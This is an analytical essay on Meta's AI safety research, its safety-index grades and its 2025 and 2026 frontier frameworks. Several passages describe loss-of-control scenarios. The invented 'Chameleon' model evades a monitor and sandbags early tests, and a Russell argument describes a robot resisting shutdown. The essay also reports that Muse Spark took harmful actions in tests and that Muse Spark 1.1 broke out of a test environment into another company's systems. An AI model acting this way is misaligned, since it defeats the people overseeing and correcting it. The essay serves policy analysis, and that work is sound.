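Meta published at least as much as OpenAI about language models in general, but about a third as much of the safety research that the institute counts. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated between January 2020 and March 2025. Each paper is split among institutions by their share of its authors, so a paper with two Meta authors out of four counts as half a paper for Meta. Meta and OpenAI had 64 papers each, Anthropic had 62 and Google DeepMind had 969. Meta's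 figure is probably much too low, because the researchers gathered papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but not from Meta's. The comparison with the institute's list is rough, since the two cover different years and count papers differently, but correcting the undercount would only make safety a smaller part of Meta's output.

Strauss and colleagues defined safety much more broadly, to include bias, privacy, security and policy. Meta ordinarily uses the word even more broadly, to include moderating posts, so it could truthfully say that it employs many safety staff even if it had no alignment researchers.

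The Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe the teams that mainly do technical safety research and to say roughly how many technical staff each has. Meta named one team for preparedness, red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults) and alignment, and another for AI security, but gave no staff numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic listed more teams but also gave no numbers. Because staff numbers can't be compared, this section compares the companies' papers instead.

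### The grades

The Future of Life Institute also has independent experts grade each company on safety. Seven experts graded the 2026 edition. Meta got an F in the first edition and came last of six companies, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Its grade was a D in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and a D+ by July 2026, when it ranked fourth of nine.

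| Edition | Meta overall | Meta's score (maximum 4.3) | Meta on existential safety | Best grade on existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | F | 0.65 | F | D+ |
| December 2025 | D | 1.10 | F | D |
| July 2026 | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ |

The "existential safety" grade is the one that bears on alignment. In 2026 the graders considered each company's strategy for controlling systems at or above human level, its monitoring of models in internal use, its published research, and its support for outside researchers. An F means that a company has no credible strategy, lacks safeguards, or adds to the danger. The graders thought poorly of every company, and some doubted the research itself. One objected that interpretability can at best detect a problem, not prevent it.

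Meta's overall grade improved for other reasons. Between the last two editions, its grade rose from D+ to C- for its safety framework and from D- to D+ for sharing information, but fell from D+ to D- for harms its products already cause. Reviewers approved of Meta starting to engage with risks from frontier models.

The institute's test is a reasonable way to find out whether Meta worked on the problem its leaders doubted, because the people who designed it take that problem seriously. The F is open to dispute as a verdict on whether Meta is a dangerous company, because the institute campaigns on loss of control and chose the criteria. Someone who thinks loss of control is a fantasy could fairly complain that any company that agrees with them would fail.

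The index omits one of Meta's contributions, the release of Llama's weights. It credits Mistral and Alibaba with giving outsiders deep access to models by publishing weights, but for Meta it mentions only evaluators' early access to Muse Spark. Llama gave academics a large model they could examine internally and retrain on their own machines, and many alignment researchers did so. The release may well be the most useful thing Meta has done for the field, but counts of Meta's own papers leave it out.

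### Filters, benchmarks and feedback

In December 2023 Meta grouped its tools for developers under the name Purple Llama, after the computer security term for combining attack (red teams) and defense (blue teams). One of the first tools was Llama Guard, a language model that classifies a user's request or another model's answer as safe or as belonging to one of several categories of harm. Developers who build on Llama can run Llama Guard as a filter.

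The other was CyberSecEval, the benchmark missing from the institute's list. It tests how often a model's code contains known security flaws when the model is asked for ordinary software, and how often the model complies with requests for help with cyberattacks. In Meta's first tests, on seven models, about 30 per cent of the code suggestions were insecure, and the models complied with about half of the requests for help with an attack. More capable models tended to write more insecure code. A later version of the benchmark included the hacking experiment with Meta's own staff that preceded Llama 3.1.

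These tools deal with malicious users and buggy output. They don't address whether a model might pursue aims of its own, an omission one would expect from a company whose leaders thought such a model was far away. But Meta had a practical reason to build the tools whatever its leaders thought. It was asking businesses to run Llama without going through Meta's servers, and those businesses needed their own filters.

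Meta also worked extensively on training models with feedback. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For Llama 2, Meta collected more than a million such comparisons. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous question is often the least safe.

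In January 2024, researchers from FAIR and New York University trained a language model on its own judgments. The model wrote several answers to each prompt and graded them, then learned to prefer its best answer over its worst. After three rounds it had become better at both following instructions and grading. The researchers tried this because, they argued, building superhuman agents would require better feedback than humans can give. So people in the laboratory that LeCun had founded, some of them at the university where he taught, were openly working on language models as a possible route to superhuman systems, and his doubts about that route evidently did not stop them.

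This is partly alignment research, since anyone who wants to supervise a system smarter than its supervisors needs something like it. But the method depends on a sound judge, and if the judge has a blind spot, each round of training may enlarge it. An alignment researcher would want to study that failure, while a product team mostly wants better answers. Strauss and colleagues observe that applied alignment work helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. Meta did plenty of alignment work that improves a product but published little that looks for hidden failures.

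### LeCun's alternative: safety in the objective

LeCun had a plan for controlling very capable machines, which he set out in 2022 and later called "objective-driven" AI. He objected that language models produce answers a word at a time and that training only makes bad answers less likely, so an unusual enough prompt may still bring one out. He wanted a machine that would have to check the likely result of any action against its rules before acting.

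Such a machine would have a world model, a component that predicts what state the world will be in after a given action. To act, it would consider possible sequences of actions, predict where each one leads, and choose the sequence with the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\; C(s_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}G(s_t)$$

Here the *a*'s are the actions, and *sₜ* is the predicted state after action *t*. *C* measures how far the final state is from the goal a person has set. *G* is the guardrail, a penalty that becomes very large whenever a predicted state breaks a safety rule. People change *C* from job to job, but engineers fix *G* in advance, and neither the user nor later training can alter it.

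Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee across a busy room. Under a made-up scoring rule, it loses one point for each second it takes, plus 1,000 points times the predicted chance that it hits somebody.

| Route | Seconds | Predicted chance of a collision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the crowd | 20 | 5 per cent | 70 |
| Around the edge | 40 | 0.1 per cent | 41 |

The robot fetching the coffee goes around the edge without having been trained to be careful, and the person who wants the coffee cannot override the guardrail by rewording the request. LeCun told TIME in 2024 that AI systems would be subservient because "We set their goals". He also expected engineers to build a machine about as intelligent as a cat long before one close to human intelligence, which would give them time to get the guardrails right on weaker machines.

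The main objection is that the robot minimises the cost it predicts, which may differ from the harm people wanted to prevent. Suppose a third route runs behind a counter, where the robot's cameras can't see anyone. It takes 25 seconds and the predicted chance of a collision is zero, so the total cost is 25. The robot now chooses the route on which it is perhaps most likely to knock somebody over. Engineers can fix this mistake, but a more capable planner searches through more plans and will find more gaps like this, including ones its engineers never thought of. Collisions are also easy to define, and it is much harder to write a function that becomes large whenever the machine misleads someone.

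Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who is also one of the institute's graders, raised a related problem with LeCun in a public exchange in 2019. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a wish to dominate or survive. LeCun answered that engineers would build in safeguards and correct the objective when problems appeared. That seems right as long as people can still correct the robot, but Russell was worried about cases where they can't.

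LeCun's design moves the alignment problem into *G* without solving it. Somebody still has to find guardrails that capture what people intend and hold up under a very strong search, which is alignment research. A laboratory that took the proposal seriously might have been expected to start this work, but FAIR put its effort into the world models and published little on how to write or test the guardrails. LeCun could say that it made no sense to test guardrails for a machine nobody had built, much as he had said about the turbojet. His view of the technology therefore gave two reasons to put off alignment research, one for language models and another for the systems he hoped would replace them.

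### Which teams Meta closed and which it opened

In November 2023, four months after releasing Llama 2, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure, and Meta said it would keep investing in safe development. The team had mainly worked on issues such as bias and fairness, so its closure is weak evidence of what Meta's leaders thought about the risk of extinction from AI, though people often cite it as a sign that Meta cared little about AI risk.

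Roy Austin, Meta's vice president for civil rights until he left voluntarily in March 2025, suggests in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026) that most of Meta's teams for responsible technology are gone. He connects this with Zuckerberg's "year of efficiency" memo of March 2023, which called for a higher proportion of engineers. Austin is a critic, and he is partly guessing about what happened after he left. His staff worked on discrimination, which no leader at Meta had called preposterous, but they still seem to have lost their positions. If he is right, doubts about catastrophe probably don't explain all of Meta's neglect.

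The first alignment appointment that outsiders noticed came with Wang's arrival. On 8 July 2025, about a week after Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025) reported that Summer Yue was joining to work on alignment and safety. She had been vice president of research at Scale AI, Wang's old company, and before that worked at Google DeepMind. Later that month, Zuckerberg made Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, chief scientist of the new organisation, while LeCun remained chief scientist of FAIR only, according to Fortune (2025).

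In August 2025 Meta split the organisation into four teams, none of them dedicated to safety. Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* describes TBD Lab, which Wang led and which builds the models, and FAIR, which Rob Fergus now ran. The other two teams handled products and infrastructure. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from every team except TBD Lab, saying that a smaller group would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. LeCun can't have been responsible for whatever effect these cuts had on safety research at FAIR, because they happened under a chief AI officer who believed that superintelligence was coming.

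By April 2026 Meta had a director of alignment and risk. In June it hired Dawn Song, Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, the three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that sold tools for attacking and guarding AI systems. *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (Axios, 2026) reports that an internal memo called safe systems "foundational" for a company that ships AI products to billions of people and builds increasingly capable agents. Koyejo went to FAIR, while Song and Li were to report to Nat Friedman, who leads products and applied research (Fortune, 2025).

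Song, one of the best-known researchers in computer security, became a vice president of AI research. An interview she gave that month suggests that her appointment did not mean Meta had embraced alignment. In it, she described the next frontier as agents that are "economically valuable" (Hale, 2026, *'The goal is not to replace humans'*). Protecting an agent from a web page that tries to hijack it is valuable safety work, but it only partly overlaps with alignment research.

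### From a belief to an empty team

LeCun's reasoning leads to a small alignment team. If language models can't reach human level, superhuman ones will never exist, and there is no use for methods to control them. If some other kind of machine does reach human level, nobody can study how to control it yet because nobody knows its design. A research manager who accepts both points will fund other work, without malice or instructions from anyone.

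LeCun ran neither FAIR nor the Llama teams in these years, so his opinion could have kept the alignment team small only if the people who did run them agreed with him or deferred to him.

Wang said in 2026 that Meta had lacked conviction that superintelligence was coming. Because his claim is about the whole company, it helps connect doubt about superintelligence to Meta's research in a way that LeCun's opinion alone can't. The doubt Wang described is more about timing than danger. A company that doesn't expect superintelligence will be slow to build it and to worry about controlling it, so this one doubt could explain both Meta's weak models and how little alignment research it did.

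Wang was not at Meta in the years he was describing, and as a new head hired at enormous expense, he had good reason to say that his predecessors lacked something. Even so, his description is more compatible than it seems with Zuckerberg's announcement in January 2024 that Meta would build general intelligence. Later that month, LeCun told TIME that human-level AI was "not just around the corner", and Meta's safety papers fell from five in 2024 to one in 2025. If Zuckerberg expected to build general intelligence soon, he wasn't preparing for it the way other laboratories were.

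Strauss and colleagues argue that corporate alignment research grew out of the philosophy of existential risk, and that this philosophy and commercial incentives together shaped what the companies studied. They criticize the philosophy because they think it drew attention away from harms that products already cause. If they are right, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have alignment teams partly because people who feared catastrophe founded or joined those companies, and Meta never grew similar teams because it had few such people.

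However, a leader's fear of AI is apparently not enough to make a company publish safety research. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has warned for years that AI might destroy humanity, but xAI has no papers on the institute's list, and the institute's reviewers found no evidence that the company has a meaningful safety team.

### The other explanations

Product pressure explains the reorganisations well. Meta moved its Responsible AI staff into product groups, and the October 2025 cuts least affected the people building its next model. Product pressure explains the lack of papers less well, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind were under the same pressure. The number of papers from Google DeepMind did fall every year from 2023 to 2025, but only from thirteen to nine.

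Meta's distance from the frontier is a more plausible explanation. Fortune (2026) was still reporting in August 2026 that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A laboratory with a weak model has less to study, because researchers can't examine how a model pursues a hidden aim if it is unable to pursue one. The timing also fits. Meta published most in 2024, when Llama 3.1 roughly matched the best models, and hardly anything in 2025, when Llama 4 was a disappointment. LeCun's opinion stayed the same in both years until he left. But Meta published so little that the pattern may be a coincidence, and it didn't need the best model to do useful work, since university researchers did useful work with Llama.

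Meta's alignment team may have stayed small because researchers didn't want to join. TechYes reports that many leading AI researchers turned Meta down in 2025. Some were already so rich that only a mission they believed in, or a company that shared their ethics, could attract them. The report is about AI researchers in general, but LeCun's ridicule probably made people who work on catastrophic risk even more reluctant. If so, skepticism would still have kept the team small, by discouraging applicants rather than by withholding a budget.

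Meta's record with outside researchers helps to distinguish between these explanations. A company doesn't need a strong model, or staff taken off its products, to fund alignment research by people who would never work for it. Google DeepMind has a fund that gives out between $5 million and $15 million a year, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a similar fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, and Anthropic pays fellows to work on safety questions for four months, mentored by its staff. The Future of Life Institute found no grant or mentoring programme of this kind at Meta. The company could easily have afforded one. Platformer cites a report that Meta planned to spend $65 million in 2026 through political committees that oppose state regulation of AI.

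Product deadlines, weak models and reluctant applicants can't explain why Meta didn't provide that funding. The remaining explanation is that nobody with authority thought the research mattered enough. That could mean that Zuckerberg had considered the danger and dismissed it, or that he seldom thought about it, and the lack of a programme doesn't show which. If he had been as afraid as Amodei, Meta would very probably have had a larger team, so by the test that compares him with a worried chief executive, doubt about the danger was a cause. It was only a permissive cause, because Meta could also have gone without a larger team if he had no opinion.

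### Whether research grew after 2025

The institute's list includes three Meta papers from the first five months of 2026. At the rate of the previous two years, Meta would have taken about a year to publish that many. This is weak evidence of growth. If Meta had published its nine papers at random times since January 2023, there would be roughly a one in ten chance of three or more falling in those five months. Research also takes time to publish, so work on some of the three may have begun before Wang's team had settled in.

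The list understates the change because it leaves out reports on individual models. Meta's April 2026 report on Muse Spark included tests for hidden aims, resistance to shutdown and the ability to tell that it was being evaluated. Meta had published nothing comparable about Llama. The safety staff were certainly doing more, even if most of it was testing a finished product rather than finding out how to build a model that would pass.

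Zuckerberg also gives a commercial reason for such work in his August 2026 essay, where he argues that people won't trust an agent that doesn't serve them. The essay came too late to have caused the appointments, but he may have held this view earlier, and the June memo about Virtue AI contains much the same reasoning. Meta was then about to launch an agent that shops with its users' money. This commercial reason is enough to explain the security hires of 2026, even if nobody at Meta had become more afraid of superintelligence.

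Competition explains Meta's tests for hidden aims less well, because customers reward alignment they can notice. They will abandon an agent that books the wrong flight, but they cannot tell whether it behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being monitored. The more likely reasons for these tests are Wang's own view of the danger and the laws that had begun to require such assessments.

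Zuckerberg's definition also fails to account for users with harmful goals. If alignment means that an agent shares its user's goals, Austin asks, what happens when the user wants to harass somebody? An agent perfectly aligned in this sense would help, and Meta would need its older kind of safety work to stop it. The commercial argument also doesn't seem to have made Zuckerberg more worried about losing control of AI. On the day he published the essay, he told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others were raising. By then, alignment research at Meta had a business case and a chief AI officer who wanted it for other reasons, but Zuckerberg still ranked loss of control below centralization as a danger.

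## The 2025 Frontier AI Framework and its 2026 revision

Meta's first safety framework, published on 3 February 2025, set out which catastrophes the company would test for. LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, and Wang still ran Scale AI. The framework covered hacking, chemical weapons and biological weapons, but not loss of control, which Meta added when it rewrote the framework in April 2026.

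Such frameworks had become common by then. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

### From a catastrophe to a decision

Meta (2025) set its thresholds by starting from six catastrophic outcomes, whereas many developers start from something a model can do. Three of the outcomes involve hacking or fraud, and three involve chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, Meta described at least one threat scenario, a way someone could use a model to cause it. It then gave examples of enabling capabilities, the skills a model would need for the scenario to work.

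One of the outcomes is widespread economic damage from long-running scams. In the scenario, criminals use a model to automate "pig butchering", a fraud in which someone befriends a victim online and later talks them into a fake investment. The model grooms victims, avoids detection, works across several platforms and moves the money, for much less than such services cost on the black market. To do this, it would have to plan many steps ahead and operate websites and software by itself.

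Suppose Meta is training a model that might manage this. The process would go roughly as follows.

1. Staff choose existing models of similar expected ability as a "reference class", so that they know what to expect and which tests to prepare.
2. They test an early version for the enabling capabilities. If it plans badly, training continues.
3. If it plans well, they test whether it could carry out the scenario, perhaps with an uplift study like the ones on Llama 3.1.
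4. They assess the risk that remains after any safeguards. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or demands more safeguards.

| Invented test result | Risk level | Action in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs the whole scam, criminals could not do it without this model, and no safeguard helps | Critical | Stop development |
| Criminals become much more effective, but must still do essential parts themselves | High | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate |
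| Criminals gain little beyond what they already have | Moderate | Release |

Meta gave no figure for how much help counts as significant. It said the science of evaluation was not good enough to provide one, and left the judgement to experts and senior decision-makers.

Even after a model reached the critical level, where the rule was to "stop development", Meta could still lower its rating to high. Meta would pause, look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe, add any it found to the framework as new scenarios, and rate the model again. This is a sensible way to correct a badly drawn scenario, but it also allowed Meta to rewrite its rules after seeing a result it didn't like.

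### The "uniquely enable" test

Meta placed a model at the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without that model. Suppose Meta and a Chinese laboratory finish models in the same month that are equally good at running scams. Criminals could use either one, so neither would be critical. The models wouldn't clearly belong at the high level either, because Meta reserved that level for models that help with a scenario but can't carry it out.

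An uplift study would not close this gap. Meta defined the comparison group as people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If the Chinese model were released first, Meta's would add almost nothing to what that group already had, so Meta would rate its risk as moderate. The framework turned Zuckerberg's 2024 argument about what people can already find into a rule. It also kept the argument's main weakness, which is that each developer can cite another's model as evidence that its own adds little.

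The framework might not have applied to a weak model such as Llama 4, which disappointed developers two months after the framework came out. Meta wrote in the introduction that the rules covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but its definition of frontier AI included only models that exceed them. Under the narrower wording, a company would have no frontier model unless it took the lead.

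### Four conditions for a catastrophe

Meta included a catastrophe in the framework only if it met four conditions. It had to be plausible, meaning Meta could identify a causal path to it and simulate at least one scenario along that path. It had to be catastrophic, with large, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. It had to be "net new", meaning nobody could already cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools. And it had to be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning people would feel the effects at once or have no feasible way to repair them.

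Loss of control meets three of these conditions fairly easily. It would be catastrophic if the system were powerful enough, no existing tool produces it, and people who cannot regain control have by definition no remedy. Only its plausibility is in real doubt. Automated AI research, the use of AI to improve AI, fits the framework less well because it is a capability and the framework starts from harms. But a scenario can connect it to a harm. For example, if AI improves faster than people can test it, they may deploy a dangerous system without knowing.

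OpenAI revised its own Preparedness Framework in April 2025, using nearly the same four conditions as Meta plus a requirement that the risk be measurable. It still kept AI self-improvement as one of three categories it tracked. So Meta's conditions didn't rule out such risks by themselves. Somebody at Meta had to judge that these risks were too implausible, or too hard to simulate, to include.

### What other companies covered

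METR's list includes the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. All six had published a version of their policy by mid-February 2025.

| Company | Version in force in mid-February 2025 | Risks covered besides weapons and hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Persuasion, and models that act or improve themselves without people |
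| Anthropic | October 2024 | Automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Automated AI research, and deceptive models that undermine human control |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Automated AI research |
| G42 | February 2025 | None |
| Meta | February 2025 | None |

G42 also left out both loss of control and automated AI research, but Meta was the only large American developer in this comparison to do so. Amazon is the most useful comparison because its leaders were not known for warning that AI might escape human control. It included automated research anyway, apparently because such frameworks normally did.

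Meta's drafters mentioned that automated AI research might make a model more capable after testing, and that deception might make test results unreliable. But neither could raise a model's risk level unless it also helped someone with hacking or weapons.

### Traces of belief in the wording

Meta said that starting from outcomes let it concentrate on the most urgent catastrophes instead of spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks from particular capabilities" that might not plausibly arise from "the technology we are actually building". This is the closest the framework comes to stating a belief about catastrophic risk. LeCun had argued that language models could not lead to dangerous superhuman systems, and Clegg had argued that existing models were too stupid to worry about. Meta's explanation is compatible with both views but does not commit the company to either, since Meta also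 said that it might add new outcomes as models changed.

The definitions are perhaps better evidence, because nobody wrote them to persuade the public. Meta defined threat modelling as working out how "threat actors" could use a model to cause harm. In every scenario, a criminal, terrorist or state uses the model as a tool, so loss of control had no natural place in the framework, however likely a drafter thought it was. In the revision, Meta changed the definition to include catastrophes that a model could contribute to without anyone misusing it.

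Meta had another reason to keep the framework narrow. It wrote that it intended to continue releasing models openly. A rating of "high" meant no release, and safeguards that might lower a closed model's rating are much less dependable once other people have the weights. A company in that position would want demanding thresholds for hacking and biology, which explains the "uniquely enable" test very well.

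This explanation accounts less well for the omission of loss of control, though it still has some force. A company that publishes model weights might reasonably prefer not to publish a rule that treats losing the ability to monitor a model or shut it down as a step towards catastrophe. But Meta could have limited such a rule to models far more capable than any it had, with almost no effect on its releases.

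Nobody knew how to test convincingly whether a model would escape its developers' control. The other companies faced the same problem but wrote provisional tests. Meta included loss of control in its 2026 revision even though it still called the field "nascent".

The deadline explains even less. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta had promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. A rush might account for loose definitions and for the description of the document as a first iteration. But Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks within about a week of Meta's and covered the subjects missing from it.

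Skepticism was therefore probably more important here than in the release of Llama 2. If Zuckerberg had held no view of the risk, Meta would most likely have copied the usual list, as Amazon seems to have done, and if he had been worried, Meta would certainly have included loss of control. Doubt about the danger changed the decision, so it meets the test for a driving cause. The main uncertainty is whose doubt it was. Many people work on a document like the framework, and although the wording fits LeCun's known views, that does not show he was involved.

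### What Meta changed in April 2026

Meta dated the second version 7 April 2026 and announced it the next day, together with Muse Spark. Meta also renamed the document the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which ends with a log of the main changes.

| Subject | February 2025 | April 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes covered | Hacking, and chemical and biological weapons | The same, and loss of control | Stricter |
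| Main test | Would the model uniquely enable a scenario? | Could it substantially contribute to one? | Stricter |
| What counts as new | What existing tools cannot do | What existing tools cannot do without general-purpose AI | Stricter |
| Target of a break-in | A fully patched company with state-of-the-art protection | An organisation with security typical of its kind | Stricter |
| Harm from the break-in | The break-in is enough | It must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | Looser |
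| Critical level | Stop development | Develop with mitigations | Looser |
| High level | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations | Mostly a change of name |
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the best | Those more capable in a risk area than Meta's own or the best models, similar to one already found dangerous, or trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Stricter |
| Who decides | "A leadership team" | The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | Clearer |

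A model "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor in the outcome. Two equally dangerous models can both be material factors, so Meta can no longer excuse its own model by pointing to a competitor's. The change in what counts as a new harm also rules out that excuse. If a Chinese model already helps people make a weapon, the harm still counts as new because people could not have made the weapon without AI.

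However, Meta kept part of the old reasoning. It still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have "existing AI models". A tester following that definition literally could find that a dangerous model adds nothing beyond what those models provide. The phrase "uniquely enable" also remains in one of the two routes to the critical level, which applies to a model whose risk Meta cannot reduce for its planned deployment.

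The 2026 revision dropped the "do not release" label for high-risk models, but this changed the policy less than the new wording suggests. The 2025 version already told staff to reduce a high risk to moderate, after which Meta could release the model. Meta now assigns the risk level before it applies safeguards, and releases the model if the safeguards bring the risk down. Keeping the old label would have been awkward for Muse Spark, which launched with a "high risk" rating before safeguards.

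Meta loosened its commitments at the critical level more substantially. In 2025 it promised to limit access to a small number of experts, and it now promises "heightened access controls". Neither version obliges Meta to secure the weights beyond what is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta still says it will continue developing such a model only once it has completed its assessments and validated its safeguards, which in practice might require a pause. It also now counts a model as critical if it is dangerous while still inside the company, whereas the 2025 levels were mainly about what outsiders could do with a model.

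Meta gave numbers for some safeguards. In one example, a system must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons, and at least 40 per cent of the time when users try known tricks to get round its refusals. A system could therefore meet this standard while giving unsafe answers up to 60 per cent of the time when users try such tricks. Meta says it may set a stricter standard for a more dangerous model.

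### How the new version measures loss of control

Meta's plausibility condition seemed to require it to show every step by which a model that did not follow instructions could cause a catastrophe. Meta could not do this, so it treated the failure of a control mechanism as the outcome. It assumed that if an AI system stopped performing as intended, catastrophic harm would eventually follow.

Meta chose two mechanisms for keeping models under control, testing before deployment and monitoring during use. Testing could fail if a model behaves differently under test, or if automation speeds up AI research until evaluators can't keep pace. The framework therefore includes automated AI research among the possible causes of lost control. Monitoring could fail if a model disables its monitor or learns to behave in ways the monitor doesn't catch.

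Staff start with fairly simple tests. They check whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, whether it can adapt its answers when it is being evaluated, and whether it can pursue a conflicting side task without doing much worse on its main one. A model that passes any of these goes on to harder tests, such as doing the work of a senior research engineer or consistently evading a monitor. At this stage the burden of proof is partly on Meta, because a model can fail if the testers cannot rule out, with reasonable confidence, that it is evading them.

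Meta also considers how often a capable model misbehaves. Its example limits are a score of at least 40 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50 per cent on a test of misaligned behaviour. These limits are lenient. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* lists five MASK scores, and even the lowest, 44.1, meets the limit. Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7 per cent of the time, apparently on the same kind of misalignment test, which is just within the 50 per cent limit. Since Meta published the limits with the model, its staff may well have known this result when they set them.

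Meta still has no formal thresholds for some threats, which it lists as subjects for more research. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, AI that operates drones or power grids, people gradually losing the skill to supervise AI, and failures of containment, such as a model copying its own weights or acquiring computing power.

In August 2026, Meta disclosed a related failure, in which Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems. A company called Irregular was testing the model's hacking ability and had failed to block its internet access, according to a letter to Zuckerberg from US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026). The break-in is relevant to the framework's hacking thresholds, but escaping a test environment is not by itself one of its loss-of-control outcomes. Blunt Rochester asked Meta what other behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or copying their own weights, it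 expected from more capable models.

### Two invented models under both versions

The first model, here called Crowbar, can break into a company with ordinary security for $500, while hired hackers would charge $20,000. It succeeds without setting off an alarm in three out of ten attempts. It fails against companies that have installed every update and follow the best security advice.

Under the 2025 framework, the critical rating depends on whether a model could breach those well-defended companies, so Crowbar would not be rated critical. Reviewers might rate it high if they thought its skills were a large step towards breaching such companies, but they would more likely rate it moderate, and Meta could then publish the weights. Crowbar would still be very useful to criminals, because many companies have only ordinary security.

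The 2026 framework starts with simple hacking puzzles. A model moves to harder tests if it solves at least 75 per cent of any category within ten attempts. This is a sensitive alarm. A model with a 13 per cent chance on each attempt has a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten:

$$1-(1-0.13)^{10}\approx 0.75$$

If Crowbar reaches that mark, it receives a provisional rating of high, and Meta may not deploy it until the harder tests are complete. One of these tests uses a realistic company network with standard defences. Crowbar is rated high if it completes even one break-in within ten attempts without triggering an alert. If each attempt had a 30 per cent chance of success, Crowbar would succeed at least once about 97 per cent of the time.

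Reviewers would also have to decide whether the financial loss was "significant", a term Meta does not define. If each victim paid $300,000, a criminal with $50,000 could make 100 attempts, succeed in about 30 and collect $9 million, which probably counts as significant. Meta could then offer Crowbar as a closed model, with refusals, monitoring and limits on use. For an open release, it would have to assume that attackers would retrain the model, and few safeguards would be likely to pass.

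If someone else had already published a model as good as Crowbar, that would have made Crowbar easier to release under the 2025 framework, but it should make no difference under the 2026 revision.

The other model, Chameleon, is excellent at programming and hides what it is doing. It completes 90 per cent of ordinary tasks. When testers also give it a forbidden side task, it completes both 84 per cent of the time, and the monitor detects only one in twenty attempts. It is no better than existing models at hacking or biology.

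Under the 2025 framework, Meta would rate Chameleon as moderate risk and could release it. There would be no scenario to test because no human threat actor is involved. Testers would treat the model's deceptiveness only as a reason to distrust its other test results.

Under the 2026 framework, Chameleon would meet the first test for evading monitoring, because it does its main job almost as well while pursuing the side task. It would also do well enough on the harder test to count as a substantial contributor to loss of control. Meta would have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and decide whether the risk level is high or critical. Critical seems more appropriate, since a model like this is dangerous to the company still developing it.

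A cleverer Chameleon would deliberately do badly in the first tests, so that it stayed at "moderate or lower" and Meta did not have to give it the harder tests that allow for hidden ability. The framework is therefore weakest against the kind of model this part is meant to catch, although Meta tries to prevent deliberate underperformance by designing the first tests to draw out a model's abilities.

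### Why Meta rewrote the rules

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that more advanced models need a more advanced approach to safety. This is convincing for biology, where Muse Spark had become worrying, but less so for loss of control, because the same announcement reports that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose that risk. Meta may have been preparing for later models, but no alarming result forced it to add the new section.

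California's SB 53 explains several clauses in Meta's second version better than its leaders' views do. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) noted that the law includes loss of control, and the law counts a model that evades its developer's control as a potential catastrophic risk. It also uses a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, requires summaries of the risks from internal use, and protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger". Meta's second version contains all of these, in some places in almost the same words. Meta would have had to write something about loss of control by 2026 even if everyone at the company had doubted the risk.

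European law seems to have had less influence on the choice of risks. METR's sample *Safety and Security Framework*, based mainly on a draft of the European Union's code of practice, covers hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Meta left out manipulation and did not set thresholds for nuclear or radiological weapons. It had refused to sign the code the year before.

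Meta also moved closer to its competitors' approaches. OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for safeguards before deployment at a high rating, and during development as well at a critical rating, which is essentially Meta's new scheme. OpenAI also measured novelty against a world without frontier AI. Since 2024, Anthropic had used software tasks of two to eight hours as an early warning of autonomy, and Meta's first test starts at two hours. Meta could have borrowed from these frameworks to make its own respectable without anyone changing their mind.

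The change in leadership best explains why Meta wrote so much about loss of control. A company that wanted only to comply with SB 53 could have covered the subject in a few vague paragraphs. Meta described how a model might recognise a test or sabotage its monitor, and promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave, including that they should accept shutdown. It also removed the sentence about theoretical risks and promised to evaluate "emergent, less substantiated risks". People who thought the subject absurd would be unlikely to have done that much work. The revision came nine months after Wang arrived, under a director with "alignment" in their title.

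The law alone would probably have led Meta to add loss of control to its framework, and a worried chief AI officer might have added it without the law. Because both were present, the revision is weaker evidence about leaders' beliefs than the original omission, which no law required.

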